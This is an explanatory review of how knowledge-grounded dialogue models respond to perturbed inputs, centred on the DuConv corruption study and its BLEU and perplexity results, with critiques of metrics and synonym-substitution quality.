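# Robustness of knowledge-grounded dialogue models to input perturbations

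## Knowledge-grounded dialogue, input perturbations and what robust means

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is the task of writing the next turn of a conversation using supplied facts. A film chatbot might receive the user's question and a few database entries about the film, while a customer-service assistant might receive a complaint and a page of the company's help text. Researchers first built small neural networks for this task, then fine-tuned language models such as BART, and more recently have placed the facts in the prompt of a large language model.

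Most test sets for knowledge-grounded dialogue systems contain clean text. Real users drop words, mistype names and phrase the same question in different ways, and the databases behind the systems contain errors too. Researchers introduce such changes, called perturbations, into a model's input, or record them as they occur, to see how the output changes. Scores usually fall under perturbation. A lower score may mean that the model relied on the surface wording of the conversation instead of the knowledge it received, but it can also come from an edit that changed the question, a scoring formula that penalises harmless rewording, or run-to-run noise.

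### The task

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning*, define the task as follows. The dialogue context $C = \{u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}\}$ contains the earlier turns, including the user's latest one. The knowledge $K$ is the set of facts that comes with it. The model has to produce the reply $u_n$. It does so one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on $C$, on $K$ and on the part of the reply already written:

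$$p(u_n \mid C, K) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(u_n^t \mid C, K, u_n^{<t})$$

For Wang and colleagues, $K$ is a set of knowledge graph triples. Each triple stores one fact in the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Titanic, director, James Cameron), where an entity is a named thing such as a person, film or place. DuConv, a Chinese-language dataset of conversations about films and entertainment, draws on about 3.6 million triples. In other systems $K$ is running text. *Difference-aware Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-grounded Conversation Generation* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses sentences from documents. In one of its datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, each turn comes with about 61 candidate sentences, and the model adds an empty sentence that stands for using no knowledge. The distinction between triples and text is less sharp for large language models, because they can read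 a triple as a line of text.

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the user's words affect both which facts the system selects and how it writes the reply. *Beyond Domain APIs* (2020) separates the work into detecting whether a turn needs outside knowledge, selecting the relevant snippets and generating the reply. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2023) also puts selection before generation, with a single selector for graphs and text. Selection is hard even on clean input. The best model that Zheng and colleagues tried on Wizard of Wikipedia chose the annotated sentence in 25.5 per cent of turns on familiar topics and 19.7 per cent on new ones. A misspelt film title can therefore spoil a reply by leading the system to select the wrong facts. Each DuConv sample already includes its relevant triples, so a perturbed question can only affect generation, whereas a drop in performance in a system that searches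 for its own facts may come from either stage.

Answers can also come from parametric knowledge, which the model acquired in training, rather than from $C$ or $K$. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen the director of *Titanic* named many times, so it can produce the right name without a triple. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, observed that large language models tend to rely on this internal knowledge even when the prompt contains exactly the right triples.

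### One question, edited six ways

Suppose a user asks who directed the film *Titanic*, and $K$ holds the single triple (Titanic, director, James Cameron).

| Edit | User's turn | K | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Who directed the film Titanic? | (Titanic, director, James Cameron) | James Cameron |
| Word deletion | Who directed film Titanic? | unchanged | James Cameron |
| Synonym swap | Who directed the movie Titanic? | unchanged | James Cameron |
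| Paraphrase | Do you know who the director of Titanic was? | unchanged | James Cameron |
| Misspelling | Who directd the film Titanc? | unchanged | James Cameron |
| Entity replaced in the question | Who directed the film Alien? | unchanged | That the supplied facts do not cover *Alien*; or Ridley Scott, if the system may use parametric knowledge |
| Entity replaced in K | Who directed the film Titanic? | (Titanic, director, Ridley Scott) | Ridley Scott, if the reply must follow K |

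The examples in the four rows on deletion, synonyms, paraphrase and misspelling preserve meaning only because they were chosen carefully. If "Titanic" is deleted instead of "the", the question becomes "Who directed the film?", and the right reply may be to ask which film, unless an earlier turn named it. A thesaurus also lists "ordered" as a synonym of "directed", but "Who ordered the film Titanic?" is about a purchase. Even a typo can change the answer, because adding one letter to *Alien* gives *Aliens*, which James Cameron did direct.

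Researchers who generate edits by the thousand therefore have to check that the edits preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues found in early trials that their paraphrasing model sometimes swapped an entity for a similar one, so they marked the entities in each sentence and trained the model to leave them unchanged. Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, asked annotators whether the original summaries still fitted 480 perturbed dialogues, and they did for 97.5 per cent. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a description of an IBM library of 68 text edits, had a language model judge whether edited texts kept their meaning. It accepted every formatting edit but only 74 per cent of word-level edits, which include typos, dropped words and synonyms. Some of those rejections may be the judge's own mistakes, but if a quarter of the edits in a "harmless"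 test set change the question, part of any drop in scores comes from models responding correctly to the changed question.

When a triple is edited, the right reply depends on what the system is for. If $K$ is an up-to-date company database, the reply should follow it, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the edit imitates an error in the database, a developer might prefer the true answer. Whether a lower score indicates a failure therefore depends on which reply is wanted. The DuConv robustness study by Wang and colleagues corrupts the triples but still scores replies against the old reference, so a model loses points for following the knowledge it was given.

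### Robust, over-sensitive, over-stable

The table sorts outcomes by whether the edit changed the input's meaning and whether the reply changed in substance. It covers only cases where the reply to the clean input was right.

| | Reply stays the same | Reply changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit keeps the meaning (Titanic becomes Titanc) | Robust | Over-sensitive |
| Edit changes the meaning (Titanic becomes Alien) | Over-stable | Robust, if the new reply is the right one |

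The terms over-sensitivity and over-stability come from Niu and Bansal's *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018), which tested dialogue models with edits that should not change the response and edits that should, such as "install" to "uninstall". Many accounts of robustness concentrate on the first kind. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, defines robustness as the ability to give accurate and relevant responses to text that contains natural-language perturbations, which in practice mostly means noise. Noise alone is a weak test, because a model that answered "James Cameron" to everything would pass all four meaning-preserving edits to the *Titanic* question without using the question or the triple. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating answers about natural hazards,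 tests both whether a paraphrased question gets a similar answer and whether a question about a different place or hazard gets a different one.

Over-stability was common in the language models of 2025. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on edited versions of 50 programming problems. The programs still passed the original tests about 85 per cent of the time as more and more words were removed from the descriptions. When the edit reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min", only 54 per cent of the programs failed the original tests. Even that figure overstates how often the models adapted, since a program that failed the old tests did not necessarily solve the new problem. Much of the stability came from the descriptive function name in the prompt. Replacing it with a neutral word lowered pass rates by 10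 to 21 points, which suggests that the models recognised a familiar exercise and reproduced its usual solution. These were coding tasks, but a title such as "Titanic" could have the same effect in a dialogue, where it may be enough on its own to make a model name the director.

Some edits make a question unanswerable, as when the question is about *Alien* but $K$ covers only *Titanic*. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, includes such edits in a test on school mathematics problems. Six families of edits, from paraphrase to irrelevant context, should leave the answer unchanged. A seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or flag the problem. The four models tested did this reliably when essential information was missing, but calculated an answer when the question had an impossible premise.

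### Measures

BLEU-1 counts how many of a reply's words also occur in a reference reply that a human wrote. With $c$ the number of words in the model's replies and $r$ the number in the references,

$$\text{BLEU-1} = 100 \times \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times \frac{\text{matching words}}{c}$$

A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, and the exponential term lowers the score of replies that are too short. The usual BLEU-4, which *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives in full, replaces the last fraction with the geometric mean of the same fraction computed for sequences of one, two, three and four words.

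BLEU-1 doesn't measure whether a reply is correct. If the reference is "James Cameron directed the film Titanic", the false reply "Ridley Scott directed the film Titanic" matches four words of six and scores 67. The true reply "It was James Cameron" matches two words of four and scores 30 after a penalty for being short. These errors partly average out over a whole test set, but the score is still only loosely related to quality. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared automatic scores with human ratings of dialogue replies and found that BLEU-4 correlated with the ratings very weakly, if at all.

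Perplexity measures how much the reference reply surprises the model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(u_n^t \mid C, K, u_n^{<t})\right)$$

where $u_n$ is now the human reference and $T$ its length in tokens. If the model gave every token of the reference a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Lower is better. The measure misses the reply that the model would actually write, since it scores only the human's. It can also move against the other scores. When Wang and colleagues gave BART access to the knowledge in DuConv, BLEU-1 rose from 36.54 to 38.91, an improvement, while perplexity rose from 3.20 to 3.86, a deterioration.

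The drop compares a score $S$ on the clean test set with the score on the perturbed one:

$$\text{drop in points} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{pert}}, \qquad \text{drop in per cent} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{pert}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. A fall from 40 to 36 is 4 points, or 10 per cent, while a fall from 20 to 17 is 3 points, or 15 per cent. Both measures miss changes that cancel out. If an edit breaks $b$ answers out of $N$ and repairs $g$ others, accuracy falls by $(b - g)/N$ although $(b + g)/N$ of the outcomes changed. Tran reports an extreme case in which swapping easily confused words barely changed mean accuracy on any model but changed around fifty answers on each.

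Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied knowledge supports a reply. There is no single formula for it, but most versions are a form of precision:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the reply that } K \text{ supports}}{\text{all claims in the reply}}$$

For triples, Sheikhi and colleagues use a narrower test. Given a triple such as (Titanic, director, James Cameron), they hide the tail entity, ask a language model which words of the reply fill the gap, and compare those words with the hidden entity. Six open models, each with the correct triple in its prompt, had average scores between 76 and 87 out of 100. Some of the shortfall may come from errors by the language model that did the scoring.

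Faithfulness does not measure where an answer came from, because a reply can agree with $K$ by drawing on parametric knowledge alone. Shomee and colleagues make this objection to measures of overlap and propose a test of dependence. They remove one claim from the supplied text and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the inverse of perplexity, computed on the answer instead of a human reference). In the *Titanic* example, if "James Cameron" stays just as probable after the triple is deleted, the model did not need the triple. Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so Shomee and colleagues had to estimate the confidence of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answers with smaller open models, which may depend on the text differently.

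Consistency leaves the reference aside and compares the model's two replies with each other. Writing $f(C, K)$ for the reply to the clean input and $f(C', K')$ for the reply to the perturbed one,

$$\text{consistency} = \text{sim}\big(f(C, K),\, f(C', K')\big)$$

where sim is a text-similarity score that equals 1 for identical texts. Gupta and colleagues, working on dialogue summaries, report one minus this quantity, and point out that consistency is sufficient but not necessary for robustness, since a good summary can take many forms. "Sufficient" is too generous. Consistency misses whether the replies are right, so a model that repeats the same mistake scores 1, and after a meaning-changing edit a high value is the very sign of over-stability.

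Models can also change their answers when the input stays the same. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, scored the same unedited questions twice, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and 7.5 per cent of the answers still flipped. They trace this to the way the hardware batches and adds up its calculations. If an edit changes 8 per cent of answers, that is therefore almost no evidence that the edit had an effect.

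### Noise in live conversations

The edits in a test set are only as realistic as the list behind them. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, drew up theirs from common phenomena in live conversations between people and bots. It has six entries, here with their variations on "book a flight from San Jose to NYC":

- abbreviations ("2 nyc")
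- casing (the whole request in capitals)
- misspellings ("buk a flight")
- morphological variants, which are other forms of the same word ("start booking")
- paraphrases ("can you book me a flight")
- synonyms ("reserve a flight")

Their models classified what the user wanted and did not write replies. Replacing words with synonyms cut accuracy on a set of airline requests from 96.9 to 57.6 per cent, largely because the classifier had associated particular words with particular intentions. Changing "flight" to "plane" could make it classify a request about flights as one about aircraft.

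Hu and colleagues model the noise that speech can introduce into a transcript, including filler words, missing punctuation and words mistaken for others that sound similar. They also model typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a count in which roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages departed from standard spelling, and takes a noise rate of about 30 per cent as closest to authentic user text. Studies of dialogue models often edit 30 per cent of words too, which is fairly realistic for misspellings and abbreviations typed on a phone. Randomly deleting 30 per cent of the words is harsher, and random deletion is not among the six phenomena that Krone and colleagues found in live traffic.

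## Corrupted test sets: how much fine-tuned generators lose

The simplest way to measure robustness is to corrupt the inputs of an existing test set, keep its reference replies unchanged and see how far the scores fall. For knowledge-grounded dialogue, the most direct test of this kind is the DuConv study by Wang and colleagues, which evaluated three fine-tuned models on eight kinds of corruption. Their BLEU-1 scores fell by 7 to 27 per cent, depending on the model and the type of corruption.

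### The conversations and the models

*Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) introduced DuConv, a dataset of about 30,000 conversations between pairs of paid crowdworkers. In each pair, the leader saw about 17 facts on two linked topics, such as a film and its star, and had to steer the conversation from one topic to the other. The follower saw only the conversation so far. The paper's models play the leader, so they often volunteer a fact where a question-answering system would wait to be asked. At most points in a conversation, several of the facts would make a sensible next remark.

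The robustness test covers three models. HRED+Know is a recurrent network that reads the conversation turn by turn, combines it with these facts into a single vector, and starts the reply from that vector. BART+Know builds on BART, a language model pre-trained to restore damaged text. It encodes each triple as a separate vector and draws on both the triples and the conversation for every word it writes. EnCo has the same architecture as BART+Know but also trains on perturbed dialogues.

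### Eight kinds of damage

Wang and colleagues made eight damaged copies of the DuConv test set. Six of the edits change the dialogue context:

- deleting 30 per cent of the words
- replacing 30 per cent of the words with random words from the whole vocabulary
- replacing 30 per cent of the nouns with synonyms from a software package
- deleting 30 per cent of the utterances, but never the last one
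- paraphrasing the context with a model trained to leave entity names unchanged
- asking ChatGPT for a noisy version, with one of 20 human-written examples of misspellings, abbreviations and similar noise as a guide

The other two edits delete or replace 30 per cent of the entities in the knowledge graph but leave the conversation unchanged. In the *Titanic* example, the user still asks about *Titanic*, but the triple now contains Ridley Scott. The results therefore don't show how the models handle a user who mentions the wrong film.

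Corrupting 30 per cent of the entities damages about half the facts, because each triple contains two entities. If each entity has a 30 per cent chance of being corrupted, a triple survives intact with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Wu and colleagues checked 100 triples from the original graph by hand and found more than 97 per cent of them accurate, so the test contains far more errors than a system built on this graph would normally encounter.

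### Scores and drops

The table gives BLEU-1 for each model. Brackets show the drop from the clean score, in points and as a share of that score.

| Damage | Input damaged | HRED+Know | BART+Know | EnCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.67 | 38.91 | 40.10 |
| Words deleted | Conversation | 29.89 (4.78; 13.8%) | 34.10 (4.81; 12.4%) | 36.03 (4.07; 10.1%) |
| Random words inserted in place of others | Conversation | 25.44 (9.23; 26.6%) | 32.37 (6.54; 16.8%) | 34.49 (5.61; 14.0%) |
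| Nouns swapped for synonyms | Conversation | 28.57 (6.10; 17.6%) | 33.50 (5.41; 13.9%) | 35.49 (4.61; 11.5%) |
| Utterances deleted | Conversation | 30.12 (4.55; 13.1%) | 34.03 (4.88; 12.5%) | 35.10 (5.00; 12.5%) |
| Paraphrase | Conversation | 28.86 (5.81; 16.8%) | 33.29 (5.62; 14.4%) | 35.33 (4.77; 11.9%) |
| Noise written by ChatGPT | Conversation | 26.78 (7.89; 22.8%) | 31.58 (7.33; 18.8%) | 34.07 (6.03; 15.0%) |
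| Entities deleted | Knowledge graph | 29.11 (5.56; 16.0%) | 32.91 (6.00; 15.4%) | 37.42 (2.68; 6.7%) |
| Entities replaced | Knowledge graph | 27.52 (7.15; 20.6%) | 31.77 (7.14; 18.4%) | 36.11 (3.99; 10.0%) |

On clean DuConv, giving BART the knowledge graph raised its BLEU-1 by 2.37 points. Even the mildest corruption, deleting words, lowered BART+Know's BLEU-1 by 4.81 points, about twice as much.

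The drops look small beside results from machine translation. In *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) misspelt each word with a probability of 10 per cent, and the BLEU score of an English-to-German system fell from 39.70 to 29.38, a loss of 26 per cent. BART+Know lost 12 per cent with 30 per cent of the words missing. The likely reason is that a translation has to carry over nearly every word of the source, whereas a DuConv leader can make a reasonable next remark after taking in little of the conversation. A modest drop in dialogue is therefore weaker evidence than in translation that a model coped with the damage.

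ChatGPT's noise was the hardest test for both BART-based models, harder than replacing 30 per cent of the words with random ones. For HRED+Know, the random words were hardest. BART's pre-training may explain the difference, because learning to restore damaged text prepares a model for missing or misplaced words. ChatGPT's edits imitate human typing, which may have been less familiar. ChatGPT may also have changed facts or names while adding noise, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking for this.

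In every row, EnCo has a higher absolute score than BART+Know, which has a higher score than HRED+Know. Wang and colleagues base their claim of robustness on this ranking, but it reflects both how good a model is to start with and how much its score drops under perturbation. Niu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary translation systems, one that falls from 40 to 38 on noisy text and one that stays at 37. A user with noisy text should pick the first system, although it is more sensitive to noise.

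The DuConv rankings change when models are compared by how much they lost instead of by score. On utterance deletion, EnCo lost 5.00 points, BART+Know 4.88 and HRED+Know 4.55, so the higher a model's score, the more points it lost. As a share of the clean score, the order reverses and EnCo lost the least, though it was almost level with BART+Know, at 12.47 and 12.54 per cent. EnCo's advantage is clear for damage to the graph, where it lost about half as much as BART+Know. For five of the six kinds of damage to the conversation, its advantage was between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

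BLEU-2, which also rewards matching pairs of words, gives a different picture again. HRED+Know lost the fewest BLEU-2 points under all eight kinds of damage. Deleting 30 per cent of the words took its score from 19.81 to 19.63, while BART+Know fell from 28.50 to 23.84. If BLEU-2 is the usual geometric mean, the share of matching word pairs can be recovered from the two published scores. With $b$ for the length penalty and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the shares of single words and word pairs that match,

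$$\frac{(\text{BLEU-2})^2}{\text{BLEU-1}} = \frac{(100\, b \sqrt{p_1 p_2})^2}{100\, b\, p_1} = 100\, b\, p_2$$

HRED+Know's BLEU-2 score rises from 11.3 on clean input to 12.9 after word deletion, and it is above the clean score for five of the eight kinds of damage. Word deletion lowers BART+Know's score from 20.9 to 16.7. Missing words are very unlikely to have improved HRED+Know's replies. The model may have produced more stock phrases, whose word pairs appear in many references. Judged by points of BLEU-2 lost, the oldest and weakest of the three models appears the most robust.

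### Why synonyms cost more than missing words

Every model lost more points from swapping 30 per cent of the nouns for synonyms than from deleting 30 per cent of all words, even though the swaps changed fewer words. The difference was 1.32 points for HRED+Know, 0.60 for BART+Know and 0.54 for EnCo. Every model also lost more from paraphrasing than from deletion. If the synonyms and paraphrases kept the meaning, the models were over-sensitive, which suggests that they depended heavily on the wording of the conversation.

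The synonym substitutions may not preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues used a Chinese package called Synonyms, which relies on word2vec, a method that gives each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear around it. The package returns the words with the closest vectors, which need not mean the same thing. In its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the ten nearest words to the Chinese word for "human face" include "picture", "geometric figure", "magnifying glass" and Mii, the name of Nintendo's cartoon avatars. Two of the ten mean "face", and they rank sixth and ninth. For "aeroplane", the list includes "helicopter", "glider" and "seaplane".

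In conversations about films, "director" and "screenwriter" appear in similar contexts, so a package like this could easily swap them. A question about who directed a film would then become a question about who wrote it.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how common such errors are in English. They took the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word from word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. On average, 1.23 of the 30 were synonyms in any sense of the word, and only 0.22 were synonyms in the sense the sentence used. Of 26,600 substitutions that a program made using WordNet, a hand-made dictionary, 20 per cent fitted the sense of the sentence and 75 per cent belonged to another sense of the word.

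These figures can't be carried over directly to DuConv, because the closest few neighbours are usually better than the thirtieth, and Wang and colleagues do not report which neighbour they picked or how many swaps kept the meaning. Still, the scores fit a mixture of good and bad swaps, since for all three models the drop for synonyms lies between the drops for deleted words and random words. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading (2026)*, a study of language models that mark students' answers, also found synonym swaps more harmful than typos or inserted words. In the failures it examined, the swap had altered the meaning or broken the grammar.

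BART+Know lost 5.62 points on the paraphrased inputs. Bad synonyms cannot explain this drop, because the paraphrasing model kept entity names and so should have preserved the film titles. Either BART+Know is over-sensitive to wording, the paraphrases changed the inputs more than they should have, or BLEU-1 penalized harmless changes in BART+Know's replies.

### When the graph is wrong

BART and HRED both scored lower with a partly wrong knowledge graph than with no graph, a comparison that Wang and colleagues do not make because the scores are in separate tables. BART without knowledge scored 36.54 on clean DuConv. BART+Know scored 38.91 with the correct graph but 31.77 when 30 per cent of the graph's entities had been replaced, which is 4.77 points below BART without knowledge. HRED scored 32.71 without knowledge, 34.67 with the correct graph and 27.52 with replaced entities.

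The fall in scores is good evidence that both models use the graph. The conversation was the same in the clean and damaged versions, so a model that relied only on its wording would have kept its score. The models also failed to discard bad facts, since one that recognised them and fell back on the conversation should have scored close to the model without knowledge. This comparison is imperfect because BART without knowledge trained without a graph, whereas BART+Know trained with one and may handle any unfamiliar graph badly. Testing BART+Know with an empty graph would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

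Wrong facts did more harm than missing ones. Replacing entities lowered BART+Know's score by 1.14 points more than deleting them did, and the other two models also lost more from replacement. One would expect this if the models copy names from the triples into their replies, because a wrong name cannot match the reference.

But copying single names probably does not explain the whole drop. Utterances in DuConv average 10.6 words, so 7.14 points of BLEU-1 correspond to about three quarters of a word per reply, ignoring the length penalty. If a typical reply contains one entity name, counted as one word, a 30 per cent chance of replacement would account for only about 0.3 words. Some of the remaining loss may come from long entries in the graph. In DuConv the tail of a triple can be a whole sentence, such as a viewer's comment on a film, and a leader who quotes it uses many of its words at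 once. The wrong facts may also have affected the rest of the reply.

A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one, because a model that ignores the graph also loses nothing when the graph is damaged. In the 2019 DuConv study, Wu and colleagues blanked out all the triples for a retrieval model, which picks its reply from a store of human-written ones, and BLEU-1 fell only from 28.2 to 28.0. Such a model would probably also lose little on a test with damaged entities, and it would look more robust than BART+Know because it barely uses the graph.

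EnCo lost 2.68 points when entities were removed and 3.99 when they were replaced, compared with 6.00 and 7.14 for BART+Know. The smaller drops may mean that EnCo's training taught it to recover when facts are damaged. They may also mean that it learned to rely less on the facts, since part of its training rewards the original reply after some of the triples have been removed. With replaced entities, EnCo scored 36.11, close to the 36.54 of BART without a graph, which fits either explanation.

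Scoring each reply twice would help distinguish these readings. *Sometimes We Want Translationese (2021)* does this for translation systems given sentences with reordered words. It compares each output with the original reference to measure robustness, and with a reference reordered in the same way to measure faithfulness to the input. If we did the same for the *Titanic* question, replacing James Cameron with Ridley Scott in the triple, the BLEU-1 scores would be as follows.

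| Reply | Against "James Cameron directed the film Titanic" | Against "Ridley Scott directed the film Titanic" |
|---|---|---|
| James Cameron directed the film Titanic | 100 | 67 |
| Ridley Scott directed the film Titanic | 67 | 100 |

The DuConv scores correspond to the first column alone, where following the supplied fact costs 33 points.

### Overlap with a single reference

DuConv supplies only one reference for each reply, although a conversation can usually continue in many ways. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a film and the other declines in the reference reply. A model instead replies "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", which is sensible but gets a BLEU score of zero. The rank correlation between BLEU-1 and human ratings was 0.17 in that study's sample of Twitter conversations and about zero in technical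 support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

BLEU-1 can be an unreliable way to choose between whole dialogue systems. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems (2022)*, crowdworkers chatted with ten systems and rated them. The overall ratings correlated at 0.97 with those from a repeat of the experiment, so the human judgements were stable. BLEU-1 correlated with the human ratings at −0.71, so systems with higher BLEU-1 tended to get worse ratings, though ten systems is a small sample.

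On DuConv, Wu and colleagues had people rate three models that scored 34.7, 29.1 and 28.3 on BLEU-1. The lowest-scoring model got the highest marks for fluency and for coherence with the conversation. Informativeness, meaning how many of the supplied facts a reply mentioned, followed the BLEU-1 order. On this dataset, BLEU-1 may therefore be somewhat useful for judging whether a model uses its facts, but less useful for judging whether its reply fits the conversation.

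Drops are more reliable than scores because each drop compares a model with itself on the same conversations and references. The effect of the model's usual style on BLEU-1 therefore largely cancels out, and a fall of seven points is unlikely to be an artefact of style. This reasoning does not apply when the perturbation itself changes the style or topic of the reply.

Suppose the reference is "James Cameron directed that film", and the model gives exactly this reply to the clean question. When a paraphrase changes "film" to "movie" in the user's turn, the model uses the new word too and answers "James Cameron directed that movie". Four of five words match, so BLEU-1 falls from 100 to 80 although the reply is just as good. People echo each other's vocabulary in conversation, and a model trained on human dialogue probably does too. This may explain some of the score drop from synonyms and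 paraphrases in DuConv.

The leader's freedom to choose a fact causes a similar problem. If the damaged conversation leads a model to mention a film's genre where the crowdworker mentioned its rating, the remark may fit equally well but share few words with the reference. Reply length also matters. In the Twitter sample, replies close to the reference in length had an average BLEU-1 of 17, against 10 for the others, although people rated the two groups about the same. Wang and colleagues do not report how the damage affected reply length.

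### Other limits of the design

Wang and colleagues averaged each score over three runs but published no spread for the damaged test sets, and they give a significance test only for clean input. Some gaps in the table are tiny, such as the 0.12 points between EnCo and BART+Know on utterance deletion. In translation, Niu and colleagues estimated the spread of BLEU by resampling the test sentences and found standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 points. The spread on DuConv is probably smaller, because its test set contains 5,000 dialogues, according to *Multiple Generative Models Ensemble for Knowledge-Driven Proactive Human-Computer Dialogue Agent (2019)*. But resampling doesn't capture the variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point should not decide a ranking.

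Five master's students rated replies to 200 DuConv samples for fluency, coherence and informativeness, and they preferred EnCo's. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of replies to damaged input, so nobody knows how many of the replies that produced the lower scores were actually worse.

Another weakness of the paraphrase test is that the paraphrasing model that produced it also generated training data for EnCo. This overlap seems to have helped EnCo only slightly. EnCo lost 0.85 points less than BART+Know on paraphrases, which is close to its margins on synonyms (0.80) and random words (0.93), neither of which it had trained on.

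All eight tests use one dataset, although the study trained models on three. The choice matters for the graph tests in particular. The gain in BLEU-1 from adding knowledge to BART on clean input differs widely between datasets:

| Dataset | BART | BART+Know | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KdConv, travel | 36.61 | 39.45 | 2.84 |
| DuConv | 36.54 | 38.91 | 2.37 |
| KdConv, music | 32.27 | 34.21 | 1.94 |
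| DuRecDial | 37.95 | 39.17 | 1.22 |
| KdConv, film | 29.68 | 29.98 | 0.30 |

KdConv is another Chinese dataset of conversations with facts attached, and DuRecDial consists of conversations that recommend things such as films. On the film part of KdConv, the knowledge graph barely improves the score. Damaging the graph might therefore lower the score only slightly, and that small drop would be due more to the dataset than to the model.

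The study also used only one rate of damage, 30 per cent, wherever it set a rate. When Niu and colleagues raised the share of misspelt words in translation tests from 5 to 20 per cent, the ranking of the systems stayed the same, but the gaps between them widened. If dialogue models behave similarly, EnCo's lead would be smaller under milder damage. The average drop may also understate the harm later in a conversation. In DuConv, the leader's opening turn has no conversation history to damage, so if the test set includes those turns, they lower the average.

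### Newer models

The three models Wang and colleagues reported on in March 2024 were small by the standards of 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the DuConv tests on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use the related datasets and scores. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging (2026)* compares fine-tuned and prompted LLaMA and Qwen models on DuRecDial, with BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 among the measures. It tests generalisation by separating familiar from unfamiliar domains, but not how the models handle damaged input.

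The nearest recent work is the hidden-entity test that Sheikhi and colleagues gave to six large language models, which avoids the worst problems of word overlap. They used only one dataset, OpenDialKG, because they could not find a more complex dialogue dataset built on knowledge graphs, and they tested whether models stick to correct facts, not how they cope with noisy conversations. The drops in the DuConv table come from fine-tuned models of the BART generation and earlier, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a current model would lose.

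## Sensitivity tests: whether models notice damaged dialogue history

In the DuConv tests, losing little on damaged input counted in a model's favor. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, interpret small losses differently. If an edit destroys some kind of information in the dialogue context, such as word order, and the output barely changes, they conclude that the model was making little use of that information. On this reading, a small drop is a sign of over-stability. By the same reasoning, the DuConv retrieval model made little use of its facts, since it lost almost nothing when Wu and colleagues blanked them out.

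### Ten ways to damage a conversation

Sankar and colleagues trained three kinds of model on clean conversations and damaged the dialogue context only at test time. Two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one word at a time, and one of these also had attention, which gives the model access to every earlier word while it writes. The third was a two-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind today's large language models. All three predicted the next turn from the conversation, without a separate knowledge input.

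The conversations came from four datasets. DailyDialog contains everyday exchanges, and Persona Chat contains small talk between crowdworkers who each play an assigned character. In MutualFriends, two people work out which friend they have in common. The bAbI dialogues are synthetic conversations about restaurant bookings.

The measure was the rise in perplexity after the damage. These are the results for DailyDialog, averaged over five training runs:

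| Damage to the dialogue context | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Only the last utterance kept | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Utterances shuffled | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Utterances in reverse order | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| First utterance dropped | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Last utterance dropped | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
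| 30% of words dropped | +1.58 | +2.03 | +1.20 |
| All verbs dropped | +0.87 | +1.37 | +0.63 |
| All nouns dropped | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |
| Words shuffled within each utterance | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| Words reversed within each utterance | +3.10 | +3.29 | +0.26 |

A perplexity of 28.73 means that the transformer gave each token of the human reply a probability of about 3.48 per cent on average. Shuffling the words lowered this to 3.46 per cent, and deleting the nouns lowered it to 3.19 per cent. The transformer therefore depended on which words the conversation contained and hardly at all on their order. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it learned something like a bag of words, an unordered collection of words.

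Their example of an unchanged reply comes from an LSTM with attention. A customer in a shop asks for Chinese-style clothing and wants to buy a silk coat. The assistant points out the coats and mentions that they are handmade. The model replied "How much is it?" both to the original conversation and to a version with every utterance scrambled. The reply fits, but it would fit almost any conversation in a shop, and a few words such as "buy" and "coat" are enough to suggest it.

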